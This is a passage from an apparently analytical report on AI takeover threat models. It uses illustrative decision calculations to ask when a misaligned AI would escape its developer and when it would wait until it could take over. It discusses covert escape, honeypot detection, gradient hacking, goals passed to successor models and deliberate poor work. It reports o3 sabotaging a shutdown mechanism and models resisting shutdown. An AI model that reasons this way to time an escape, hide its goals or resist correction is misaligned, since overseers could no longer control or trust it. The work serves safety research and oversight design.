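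Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, debated this with her in the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. He argues that robots' hands are still much worse than ours and that robots break down too often. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still hadn't by the time of the interview.

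Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of the people who run particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could fill the gaps by trial and error.

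For takeover, the number of people the AIs would still need matters more. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks far more would be needed, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are spread all over the world. If the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He accepts that an AI could run a whole society by giving people instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, if the people were willing, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

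An AI might be able to watch or bribe a few thousand workers, but tens of millions could organise a strike, and the AI would face that risk for as long as it needed them.

Robots could not replace so many people quickly. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The current supply of these gears would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

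Even at 10 million a year, it would take several years to replace the workforce Lee has in mind. But these estimates leave out robots that build other robots, and assume ordinary human managers are in charge. A very capable AI might do better, or might get people to run the factories for it without telling them why.

### Taking over without leaving

An AI that seizes power from outside its developers' systems must first escape and survive, so it reaches the escape threshold before the takeover threshold. But an AI might be able to take over without ever leaving those systems.

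In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use the most advanced AI systems internally before anyone else can. Such an AI would work close to the hardware in Karnofsky's calculation. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that a rogue deployment inside the company can be substantially worse than stolen weights, either because the AI is close to this hardware or because it can interfere with the company's work.

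Hidden copies on the developer's machines count as an escape under the definition used here, so a takeover that relied on them would still come after escape. Takeover can come first only if the AI takes power through copies that the developer has approved. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* allows for this case by separating catastrophes that involve a rogue deployment from those that happen with every safety measure in place. For example, a developer might let a misaligned model do most of its research and train the models it sells to governments. The misaligned model could then shape the goals of those systems without starting an unapproved copy of itself.

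*Could a company overpower nations?* describes two ways a company might use AI to gain power over the US government. It could sell the government an AI that was secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive, which would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. The essay is about the power of private companies, but a misaligned AI that controlled a company's models could use either route. Both depend on AI improving too fast for anyone else to catch up.

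People could also hand power to AIs without any plot. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a 2016 essay by Sotala, lists ordinary automation as one of four routes to a decisive advantage. In this scenario, firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or faster. The remaining jobs call for more flexible AI, which gives firms a reason to develop it and hand those jobs over too. Eventually AIs control large parts of society. Karnofsky likewise expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable.

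If developers keep tight control of their model weights, an AI might help run armies and power grids for years without being able to copy any files out of its data centre. But if it became strong enough to seize power, it could probably also force someone to release its weights. It would then gain both abilities at almost the same time, with no long period in which it could escape but not take over.

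### What sets the time between them

The time between an AI becoming able to escape and becoming able to take over depends on the defences it faces as well as the pace of AI progress. Better protection of model weights shortens this gap by making escape harder, while better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons lengthen it by making takeover harder. Giving AIs more control over factories or weapons shortens the gap by making takeover easier.

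An escaped AI might also close the gap between escape and takeover on its own, by multiplying. Caution could make this easier, because if people used only a small part of the world's computers for human-level AI, the rest would be available to any AI that escaped. In Karnofsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI could rent or hack some of those computers and use its earnings to run more copies of itself. Sotala makes a similar point about a "hardware overhang", in which computers improve faster than AI software. A breakthrough in software could then let thousands or millions of AIs start running almost at once.

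In other routes in Sotala's essay, AIs design faster computers or more intelligent AIs, which then do the same. Either route could make the gap very short. He adds that faster computers would come more slowly while AIs still needed people to manufacture them.

We can use METR's time horizon to roughly gauge the gap between escape and takeover. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover needs a time horizon 16 times as long as a lasting escape does. The horizon would then have to double four times to get from one to the other.

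| Time per doubling | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|
| 89 days | About 12 months |
| 4 months | 16 months |

The faster rate is METR's figure for progress since 2024, from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The slower rate is close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which is based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. It is hard to use newer models to determine which rate is right, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by spring 2026.

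Progress may be slower when measured by the tasks that models complete reliably. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of coding tasks agents can reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year. The length at least tripled, so it doubled every seven or eight months at most. At that rate, four doublings would take up to two and a half years.

The factor of 16 is invented, but the wait grows much more slowly than the factor. If the true factor were 256, the horizon would have to double eight times instead of four, so the wait would be twice as long.

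A bigger problem is that task length is a poor measure of the ability to take over. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and nobody is trying to stop the model from finishing them. In a takeover, opponents would adapt to the AI's moves. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so there is also no human completion time to compare with.

A short horizon can still be good evidence that a model is too weak. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen describes how METR relied mainly on this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes was well below what METR thought rogue replication would require. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which made the same argument harder to make, though it doesn't mean Opus 4.6 could replicate in the wild, let alone defeat humanity.

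Getting better at long tasks doesn't by itself give an AI the physical means to take over. An AI that had to do without people might have to wait years for enough robots. But if people had already put an AI in charge of an army, it might need no further improvement to take over.

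## Escape now or wait: the choice step by step

During the months or years between the two thresholds, a misaligned AI could try to escape, or it could keep working for its developer until it was strong enough to take over. We can compare these options by how likely each is to get the AI what it wants.

Suppose the AI has one ambitious long-term goal. Carlsmith's example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it pursued this goal during training, it might make a dozen paperclips before someone caught it and changed its goal. If it took part in a successful takeover, it could make 10⁷⁰. Anything it could achieve while working for its developers, or after escaping without a takeover, would matter little by comparison. It can therefore judge each plan solely by the chance that its goal ends up determining the future.

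Suppose also that the AI's estimates of these chances are roughly correct. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the same assumption, and treats a takeover attempt as rational only if it has a realistic chance of success.

Training might never produce such an AI. In 2023 Carlsmith considered an AI that was trained with the usual methods, was somewhat more capable than humans, had coherent goals and understood its situation. He estimated a chance of about 25% that it would be performing well largely to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. The calculation below assumes that an AI of this kind exists and works out what it would do.

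### If the developer notices the escape

An AI that waits may lose its chance. The developer might retrain it, retire it or replace it with a newer model that wants something else. Call the probability of this in any three-month period the replacement risk, *h*. If the AI needs *n* more periods to become capable of takeover, it has a probability of (1 − *h*)ⁿ of getting there with its goal intact. A takeover attempt at that point succeeds with probability *q*, so the value of waiting is:

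*s* = (1 − *h*)ⁿ × *q*

An AI that tries to escape has a probability *p* of getting a copy out, and the escaped copies have a probability *r* of eventually winning. If the developer notices the attempt, it will shut down or retrain the original, so the AI can win only through the escaped copies. Its chance of winning is then *p* × *r*.

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities. For illustration, let *q* be 0.8, *n* be 6 (a year and a half), *p* be 0.5 and *r* be 0.3. Escape is then worth 0.15. If the replacement risk is 0.10, waiting is worth 0.9⁶ × 0.8, or 0.43, so the AI waits. If the risk is 0.35, waiting is worth 0.06, so the AI escapes. The two options are worth the same at a risk of about 0.24.

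These risks are high because the AI faces them again every three months. A risk of 0.24 per period adds up to a 67% chance of losing everything within a year. The AI accepts this much risk by waiting because escaping now is so unlikely to succeed. If it were sure to survive until it was capable of takeover, its chance of winning would be over five times as high as if it escaped now.

The choice also depends on the length of the wait. At a replacement risk of 0.10, the AI would leave if takeover capability were 16 periods (four years) away. But changing *q* and *r* by the same factor doesn't affect the choice. If better defences halved both, for example, each option would be worth half as much.

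### If nobody notices

An AI that secretly gets a copy out can leave the original at work. The copy might then win from outside, and the original might still win from inside. If the two outcomes are independent, the probability that both fail is (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*).

Let *p* now be the chance of getting out without anyone noticing, and suppose that a failed attempt costs the AI everything. A covert escape is then worth:

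*p* × [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)]

The AI leaves if this is greater than *s*. The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before.

| Replacement risk per three months | Risk over a year | Waiting | Noticed escape | Covert escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 59% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 76% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 82% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

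The switch now comes at a replacement risk of about 0.19 instead of 0.24. The change is modest because an even chance of losing everything is a large risk to take for a second route.

A better chance of getting out makes more difference. At a replacement risk of 0.10, a covert escape beats waiting only if *p* is above about 0.71. If *p* is 0.8, a covert escape is worth 0.48 and waiting is worth 0.43, so the AI leaves. If the developer were certain to notice, an escape with the same *p* would be worth only 0.24, and the AI would stay.

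The assumption that a failed escape would lose the AI everything may be too strong. AI agents often overstep their limits while trying to finish a task, and an engineer might mistake a failed escape for another such case. With *p* back at 0.5 and the risk at 0.10, the AI would try to escape if fewer than about 40% of failed attempts exposed it. A developer could change that decision by investigating failed attempts more carefully, without making escape harder.

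Assuming independence, on the other hand, overstates the AI's chances, because the copy and the original would face many of the same opponents. If the copy could win only when the original would have won anyway, the escape would add nothing. Their chances can't be that closely linked, because at a risk of 0.10, about four-fifths of the danger to the original is that the developer replaces it before it can act, and a copy outside doesn't share that danger. But people might find the copy months later and trace it back to the original, so the escape has to stay secret for as long as the AI wants to use both routes.

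### Would its goal survive the wait?

How high the replacement risk is depends partly on training. An AI that hides its goal does whatever training rewards, regardless of what the goal is, so it may seem that training would not change the goal.

Carlsmith doubts that this protects the goal very well. Training keeps adjusting the AI's skills to improve its performance, and its goals may be tangled up with those skills. The exact content of the goal also no longer affects how the AI behaves, so the AI could drift from one hidden goal to another. Carlsmith first heard this last objection from the researcher Katja Grace.

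The AI might try to protect its goal through gradient hacking, which means behaving in training in ways that steer how training changes it. If it learned to do this before it could take over, it could wait with less risk of training changing its goal. But an AI might be good at computer hacking and persuasion, and therefore close to being able to take over, while having little control over its own training.

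Some changes to the AI's goal would not be disastrous for it. An AI that wants a galaxy full of paperclips might be nearly as happy with a successor that wants slightly larger ones. Small changes add up, though, and each new version of the AI would judge the next change by its own goal, not the original one. An AI that accepts a small change every few months may end up with a goal very different from its original one.

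Developers also replace whole models, and AIs increasingly help them do it. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that an AI doing this work is building its replacement, not improving itself, and that its company will discard it as soon as the replacement is ready.

We can also count replacements instead of months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within nine months of Opus 4. At that pace, four new models would arrive during the year and a half in the example. Suppose the AI's goal is at risk only when a new model replaces the old one. The AI would then escape now if each new model had more than about a 34% chance of not sharing that goal. Faster progress wouldn't change this figure if takeover were still four models away, because the AI would face the same number of replacements in less time.

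So a lot depends on whether a successor model would want the same things. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives an example with hypothetical future OpenAI models. GPT-6 wants to make something he calls data structure X, but OpenAI's precautions are good enough that it will never escape. GPT-8, two years later, will be able to escape. GPT-6 can keep its own goal safe by behaving well in training, but this achieves nothing unless GPT-8 also cares about data structure X.

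GPT-6 might pass its goal on to GPT-8 by helping to train GPT-7, which would then help to train GPT-8. Each model would have to know how to give its successor the goal, get an opportunity to do so and avoid detection. Each might also have to do its assigned work badly on purpose, which could attract attention. If each step had a 50% chance of working, the goal would reach GPT-8 only a quarter of the time.

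GPT-6 wouldn't need to arrange anything if similar training tended to produce similar goals. It could then wait with little to lose from being replaced, or help GPT-8 by leaving hidden weaknesses in the code that GPT-8 would run on. *h* would be close to zero however often the developer released a new model. Of Carlsmith's alternatives to the usual story of an AI guarding its own goal, the two that worry him most are that similar training might produce similar goals and that AIs with different goals might cooperate.

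If this is right, a developer that varied its training methods would make its AIs less willing to wait, because they would have less reason to expect the next model to finish what they had started.

### A formal model of confrontation

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) seems to give a much stronger reason to act early. Saklakov considers an AI that can either comply with its overseers or "confront" them, meaning permanently remove their ability to shut it down.

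The AI gets one unit of reward for every time step in which it runs. Humans have a fixed chance *k* of shutting it down in each step while it complies. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now. An AI with γ near 1 is very patient. Complying forever is worth:

1 ÷ [1 − γ(1 − *k*)]

If the AI confronts humans, it pays a one-off cost *C* and gets no reward in that step. After that it collects a unit per step forever, which is worth:

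γ ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*

The AI confronts if the second amount is larger. Saklakov's examples show how much this depends on patience.

| Patience (γ) | Shutdown risk per step (*k*) | Value of complying | Value of confronting, before the cost | The AI confronts if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | It never confronts |

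The very patient AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk. The least patient would rather collect its reward now, even with a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. For an AI to prefer a confrontation that carries no penalty, γ only has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 + √*k*), which is about 0.91 for a 1% risk.

Saklakov concludes that a capable misaligned AI with long-term goals will confront humans by default. But in his model, he assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which means the AI already has takeover capability and gains nothing by waiting to become stronger. He shows that such an AI should act at once or never. He acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's chances or lowered the cost, as it would for an AI that can escape but not yet take over.

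The result changes a great deal if confrontation can fail. Suppose confrontation itself carries no penalty, but the AI gets no further reward if it fails. The very patient AI in the first row now needs a success rate above about 51% to prefer confrontation, because complying gives it 50.25 and successful confrontation gives it 99. An AI with the 15% chance of success from the earlier example would comply.

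Saklakov's AI also values its ordinary work, since it earns reward for every step it runs. An AI that cares only about controlling the future gains nothing but time by complying. It would have a strong reason to wait if it could improve its odds of success, but otherwise it would accept much worse odds than Saklakov's AI would.

The second half of the paper covers how people respond. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, and both sides know this, people do best to shut it down before it acts. The AI expects this, so it has no reason to cooperate. Peace is stable only if fighting would leave the AI worse off.

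That argument works only if each side knows the other's incentives, but the misaligned AI in Bostrom's story survives because people don't know its goals. Even so, the argument suggests that the risk of replacement can change. If people catch one AI trying to escape, they may retrain other models from the same developer and watch them more closely. An AI that was willing to wait might then have less time than it thought and a smaller chance of escaping.

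### Other AIs

Sotala adds the danger of a rival AI. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each should act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

We can add to the calculation a further risk in every period, that a rival takes control first. The AI waits if it faces only a replacement risk of 10%, or only a rival risk of about 16% per period. If it faces both, it does better to escape now.

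This assumes that escape protects the AI from its rival, which it may not. A rival that takes over the world can hunt down escaped copies, so competition lowers *r* as well as *s*. Competition makes early escape more attractive only if the AI can use its head start to build defences or hinder the rival. Sotala suggests that some AIs might defect only to hold off stronger systems, and they would be counting on using their head start in this way.

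Saklakov likewise suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might confront humans first to get ahead of the other. He conjectures that a single AI willing to seize power could destabilise a world in which all the others preferred peace. He says a proper analysis would have to specify what each AI gets from every combination of choices.

Two AIs that fear each other can also push each other to act early. An AI that expects its rival to wait may be willing to wait too. If it suspects that the rival is about to act, it should act sooner, which gives the rival more reason to hurry. The two could avoid this by agreeing to wait and share power afterwards, but each would need some way to trust the other.

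Even an AI on the winning side might not get much. Carlsmith imagines an AI in training at a second-tier company. It can see that AIs will probably rise up together within a few years, and it could survive to take part by behaving well. But by then many AIs with different values would be competing for power, and they might shut it out.

If the AI expected a quarter of the power after a joint takeover, and valued power in proportion to how much it had, waiting would be worth 0.11 instead of 0.43, less than the 0.15 it could get from a noticed escape. This comparison assumes that escaping would let the AI win alone. If the escaped copies had to share power with the same parties, both values would shrink and the AI would still wait.

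### How good would its chances be?

The argument for waiting depends on *q* being much larger than *r*. One reason to expect this is that the AI's prospects may suddenly improve. Redwood Research calls a misaligned AI "early" if it has no more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Redwood guesses that an AI's prospects improve drastically once AIs can do all the work of AI research. They would then have more power and less supervision, and probably more of the skills needed to plan a takeover.

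An AI inside a leading developer would be well placed when that happened. An AI running on rented servers would have much less hardware and no part in training the next models. If escaped copies had only a 1% chance of winning, and the other numbers stayed the same, the AI would attempt an escape that would be noticed only if its risk of being replaced were above about 57% every three months.

Escape doesn't stop AI progress either. It protects an AI from retraining, but each new model makes the escaped AI weaker by comparison. A comment on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* says that a model which sees replacement as death is "on death row by default", but that hiding on a secret server isn't a permanent solution. To survive in the long run, the model would have to stop all research that could lead to a hostile superintelligence and keep people from retaliating.

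The AI's chance of escaping may also be lower than it looks, because developers can plant fake opportunities to see whether an AI takes them. If half of the apparent opportunities were fake, a chance of 0.8 would fall to 0.4. The value of a covert escape at a replacement risk of 0.10 would then fall from 0.48 to 0.24, and the AI would go back to waiting.

Carlsmith's *The goal-guarding hypothesis* lists three conditions an AI must meet before it will feign good behaviour to gain power. It has to understand its situation, have goals that reach beyond the task it is being trained on, and conclude that doing well in training is the best way to achieve those goals. His *Scheming AIs* discusses the third condition in terms close to the quantities used here: the goal has to last until there is an opportunity, the attempt has to be likely enough to succeed, and the AI's values have to get enough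 power afterwards.

Carlsmith adds that the opportunity has to come soon enough for the AI to care about it. In his example, an AI that wants gold coins over the next six months has no reason to plan for escape or takeover if it can't do either for at least a year. He thinks the arguments that an AI would care equally about every moment in the future are fairly weak, though many discussions assume it would.

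Impatience favours an early escape if the escaped copies would take over sooner than an AI that stayed inside, or if the AI would be satisfied with freedom alone. The copies may not be faster, since they too may need years to take over. Carlsmith thinks that some AIs might be content to roam the internet while humans stayed in charge, but the AI in this calculation has too ambitious a goal for that.

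He doesn't think any of these conditions is a decisive objection to the idea that AIs will feign good behaviour, but the plan could fail if any of them isn't met. An AI that found the plan unpromising might pursue its goal openly from the start, and training would then probably change the AI before it became dangerous.

### Escaping later

So far the AI has had to choose between escaping now and waiting until it can take over. It could also escape next month or next year. If it is getting more capable, it may by then be better at escaping and at surviving afterwards.

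The AI should put off a noticed escape for one more period if its chance of success, *p* × *r*, will grow enough to outweigh the replacement risk. The chance has to grow by at least 11% if that risk is 0.10, and by at least 54% if it is 0.35. Even at the higher risk, an AI that could escape today with a 0.15 chance of eventually winning would wait three months if it expected that chance to be above 0.23 by then.

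So when waiting for takeover is a bad plan, the AI will leave once its prospects are no longer improving fast enough to justify waiting, which may be some time after it becomes able to escape. An AI that has only just become able to escape may be improving quickly, which gives it a reason to wait a while. In terms of the levels defined earlier, *D* could fall anywhere between *E* and *T*.

The opportunity to escape might disappear while the AI waits. An AI that has found a flaw in its developer's security can use it only until someone fixes it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies the same problem for governments that know of a flaw in a rival's computers. Using the flaw may reveal it to the rival, but if the government saves it for a more important occasion, the rival may fix it first.

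Their model has two main quantities. *Persistence* is the chance that the flaw will still be usable next year if the government doesn't use it, and *stealth* is the chance that it will still be usable if the government does. The stakes vary randomly from year to year, and the government has to decide how high they must be to justify using the flaw. A payoff a year from now counts 90% as much as one today.

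When stealth is half of persistence, a government should use the flaw at once, even on a roll of 1, if persistence is 10%, but wait for a 4 or higher if persistence is 100%. Higher stealth gives it less reason to wait. With persistence at 80%, a government should wait for at least a 3 if stealth is 10%, but use the flaw on any roll if stealth is also 80%, because using it then doesn't make it less likely to survive. Governments also have more reason to wait if a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

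An AI has reason to wait for a chance at takeover, because takeover is an extreme case of a rare event that matters far more than everything else. A covert escape is more like a stealthy attack, which favours acting sooner. Axelrod and Iliev therefore reach, by different reasoning, the same conclusion about detection that follows from the calculation above.

The model has been applied to Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four unknown flaws, any of which might have been fixed at any time, but its designers hid it so well that it went undetected for 17 months. The model implies that the attackers should have used it as soon as possible, and they apparently did. This is weak support for the model, since the case was picked afterwards and the attackers' beliefs had to be guessed.

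A flaw that an AI could use to escape might last for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. If flaws at an AI developer lasted that long, the AI would probably be replaced before the flaw was fixed. But AI systems are now good at finding vulnerabilities, and a developer can use them to check its own software. If the flaw had a 20% chance of disappearing every three months, an AI with a replacement risk of 0.10 would need its chance of success to grow by 39% per period to justify waiting, rather than the 11% it would need if the flaw were certain to remain.

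An AI's choice differs from a government's in two ways. A government may want to use the same flaw many times, but an AI no longer needs the flaw once it has got its weights out. And in Axelrod and Iliev's model the stakes go up and down at random, while an AI can expect its abilities to keep growing, which gives it a reason to wait that the governments in the model don't have.

### Waiting only until escape

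Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the end of the AI's wait earlier than Bostrom does. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it was too late for anyone to respond, for example until it could escape onto the internet. In Bostrom's account, the AI waits until it has a decisive strategic advantage, which it gains later than the ability to escape unless it gains both at once.

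The difference comes from what they expect an escape to look like. In their account, the company may not notice that its AI can escape, or that it has escaped. By the time anyone finds out, the AI could have copies in a rogue state's data centre, or much smaller and more efficient ones on stolen computers.

In this report's terms, they are describing a covert escape with high *p* and *r*. Suppose *p* is 0.95, *r* and *q* are both 0.8, and the AI faces no replacement risk. Waiting is then worth 0.80 and a noticed escape 0.76, so an AI that expected its developer to notice would stay. A covert escape is worth 0.91, so an AI that expected to escape unnoticed would leave at once, even though it could safely wait.

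If a later takeover were certain to succeed and waiting carried no risk, the AI would gain nothing by sending out a copy first. Yudkowsky and Soares's AI has a reason to leave early because something could go wrong if it stayed, and because it loses so little by leaving.

Their argument is about an AI smarter than its developers and may be sound for that case, but it is less informative about the first AI able to escape. David Rein estimates that a current model doing anything substantial inside Anthropic would be noticed within days or weeks. An AI in that position would have to choose between waiting and an escape that people would soon notice. With the illustrative numbers, it would stay unless it expected to lose its goal fairly soon.

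## How the AI's goals and other options change the answer

The AI in that comparison wants to control as much of the future as it can and doesn't care how long this takes. An AI that wanted something smaller, or wanted it sooner, would have less reason to wait until it could take over. It would also have options besides escaping and waiting, such as telling its developer what it wants and asking to be paid.

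### Goals that modest resources satisfy

A modest goal that the developer refuses to satisfy makes an AI more likely to defect once it can escape, instead of waiting until it can take over. Suppose an AI wants a little computing power for its own project, and its developer won't provide any. A copy on a rented server could get it everything it wants without defeating anyone. The ambitious AI valued a noticed escape at only 0.15, because its escaped copies would probably lose in the end. If the modest AI has the same 50% chance of getting out, and its copies have a 90% chance of lasting long enough to finish the project, escape is worth 0.45. Waiting at a replacement risk of 0.10 is worth slightly less, at 0.43, so the modest AI escapes.

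If the developer does satisfy it, the AI may have no reason to defect at all. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, and then paying them. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. Forethought suggests this measure of how much an AI values having *w* dollars:

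u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The value never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes, and α sets how quickly extra money stops mattering. If α is 0.01, having $394 is worth 0.98 and owning the universe is worth 1. If the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay, it will cooperate for about $394, or a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it were sure of getting paid.

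Payment can work even if the AI is harder to satisfy. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the price rises to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks a developer could afford for a very capable worker. But payment only works if the AI thinks it is more likely to get paid than to win. An AI that is almost certain of winning will rebel anyway, so payment moves the point of defection beyond the takeover threshold.

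A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that we would then lose the warning from a failed early rebellion. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would give a similar warning without doing damage.

Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to misbehave. An AI with a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating might prefer to steal $10 if the theft were 99% likely to succeed. An AI with α at 0.01 would cooperate, but one about seven times as risk-averse would steal. For the same reason, a very risk-averse AI might attempt an escape that nobody is likely to notice. Another problem is training AIs to be cautious about stakes far larger than any in their training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* investigates this in Qwen3-8B, a small open model trained on small gambles.

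Some goals are very easy for a developer to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score from whatever grades its work, and the developer could simply give it one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying such goals as long as the AI isn't caught undermining its developer. This wouldn't work for an AI that wants to influence the weights its developer deploys, or distant events that the developer can't control. It may also be hard to find out what an AI wants. The essay reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when offered a choice of rewards, generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

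*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that one insatiable preference makes an AI's preferences as a whole insatiable. Similarly, a person with plenty of oxygen may still want to keep improving the world. This is true, but an AI that always wants more won't necessarily risk what it has. Suppose the developer already provides 90% of what an AI cares about, and only takeover would provide the rest. If the AI would lose everything in a failed attempt, it would need a better than 90% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

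That reply works only if the ambitious part of the AI's goals can matter to it only up to a limit. If the AI values each additional paperclip as much as the last, the prospect of 10⁷⁰ of them outweighs any wage, and the AI makes the same choice as before.

### Goals limited in time

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, with closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An AI that cares only about tonight gains nothing from a takeover next year. It might break out of a test environment to finish tonight's task, much as METR's agents overstepped their limits, but otherwise it has no reason to defect.

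Other goals place gradually less value on later years. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests giving an AI the goal of keeping a tungsten cube on "Dario's desk", presumably that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Each year would count 21% less than the one before. Half the total value would then come from the first three years, while the model was in use, and half from all the years after.

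Suppose the developer keeps the cube there for three years, but will remove it when the model retires. If the AI rebels today with a probability *s* of success, its expected value is *s*. If it works for three years and rebels on its last day with the same chance, its expected value is 0.5 + 0.5*s*, which is always more. It therefore rebels just before it retires, even if it is still far too weak to have a good chance of success. The developer could remove this motive by promising to leave the cube there permanently.

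An AI that gets nothing from its work has the opposite incentive. At the same discount rate, waiting a year and a half reduces the value of its goal by about 29%. If escape alone would satisfy it, this moves the point at which it would defect closer to the point at which it can escape.

### Whether a copy counts

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, a law article on telling AI agents apart, call a goal indexical if whoever holds it wants to achieve it personally. If you want to climb Kilimanjaro, you aren't satisfied when your friend climbs it. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise want to be the one that helps. An AI that wants paperclips to exist can leave any copy to make them, but one that wants to make them itself needs the copy to be the same AI.

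If an AI with an indexical goal cares only about the running instance, the process working on one task with its own context, then a copy on another server saves nothing it values. The instance may also end when its task does, long before any takeover. Such an AI would have less reason to defect on reaching either threshold, although it might still resist being switched off. Arbel and colleagues add that the weights may not be enough to carry an agent's goals, which could also depend on its memory or on a group of other agents. To escape with those goals intact, the AI would have to copy more than its weights.

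Shutdown tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, give some evidence on how models treat copies. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers then told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models care about their copies. That may be right, but the warning might also have increased resistance just by making shutdown sound more serious. It would be more informative to tell the models that other copies would keep running and see whether they resisted less.

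Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tried changing what a model means by "I". They trained versions of five open-weight models on short dialogues that identified the model with its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They used 1,200 dialogues for each version, which explained what the model was and when it would end, but not what it should want. They then gave the models hypothetical choices.

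| What the model learned to call "I" | Identifies an identical copy as itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves making a copy of itself that nobody needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
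| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

A model that identifies with its weights usually accepts shutdown if the same weights survive elsewhere. This could make escape more attractive, since a copy outside would count as survival, but so would a copy in the developer's archive. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because they might try to avoid shutdown. An archived copy might satisfy an AI that only wants to exist, but it wouldn't help an AI achieve any other goal unless somebody ran it.

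The models in this experiment could only pick answers and had no tools or access to their own weights. Hao and Ho therefore measured stated preferences, and a model that approves of copying might never try it.

Identity also affects the cost of paying AIs. Paying one instance is enough if instances care about one another's income, but the developer has to pay them all if each cares only about its own. Forethought recommends paying them all anyway because the wages are so low.

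### Successors that want the same things

An AI loses little by being replaced if the new model shares its goal. In the earlier example, an AI facing a 35% risk of replacement escaped because a noticed escape was worth 0.15 and waiting was worth only 0.06. If half of its possible replacements would share its goal, the risk of being replaced by a model with a different goal is 17.5%. Waiting is then worth 0.25, so the AI stays. Shared goals therefore delay defection, moving it closer to the point where takeover is possible, though a later model may carry it out.

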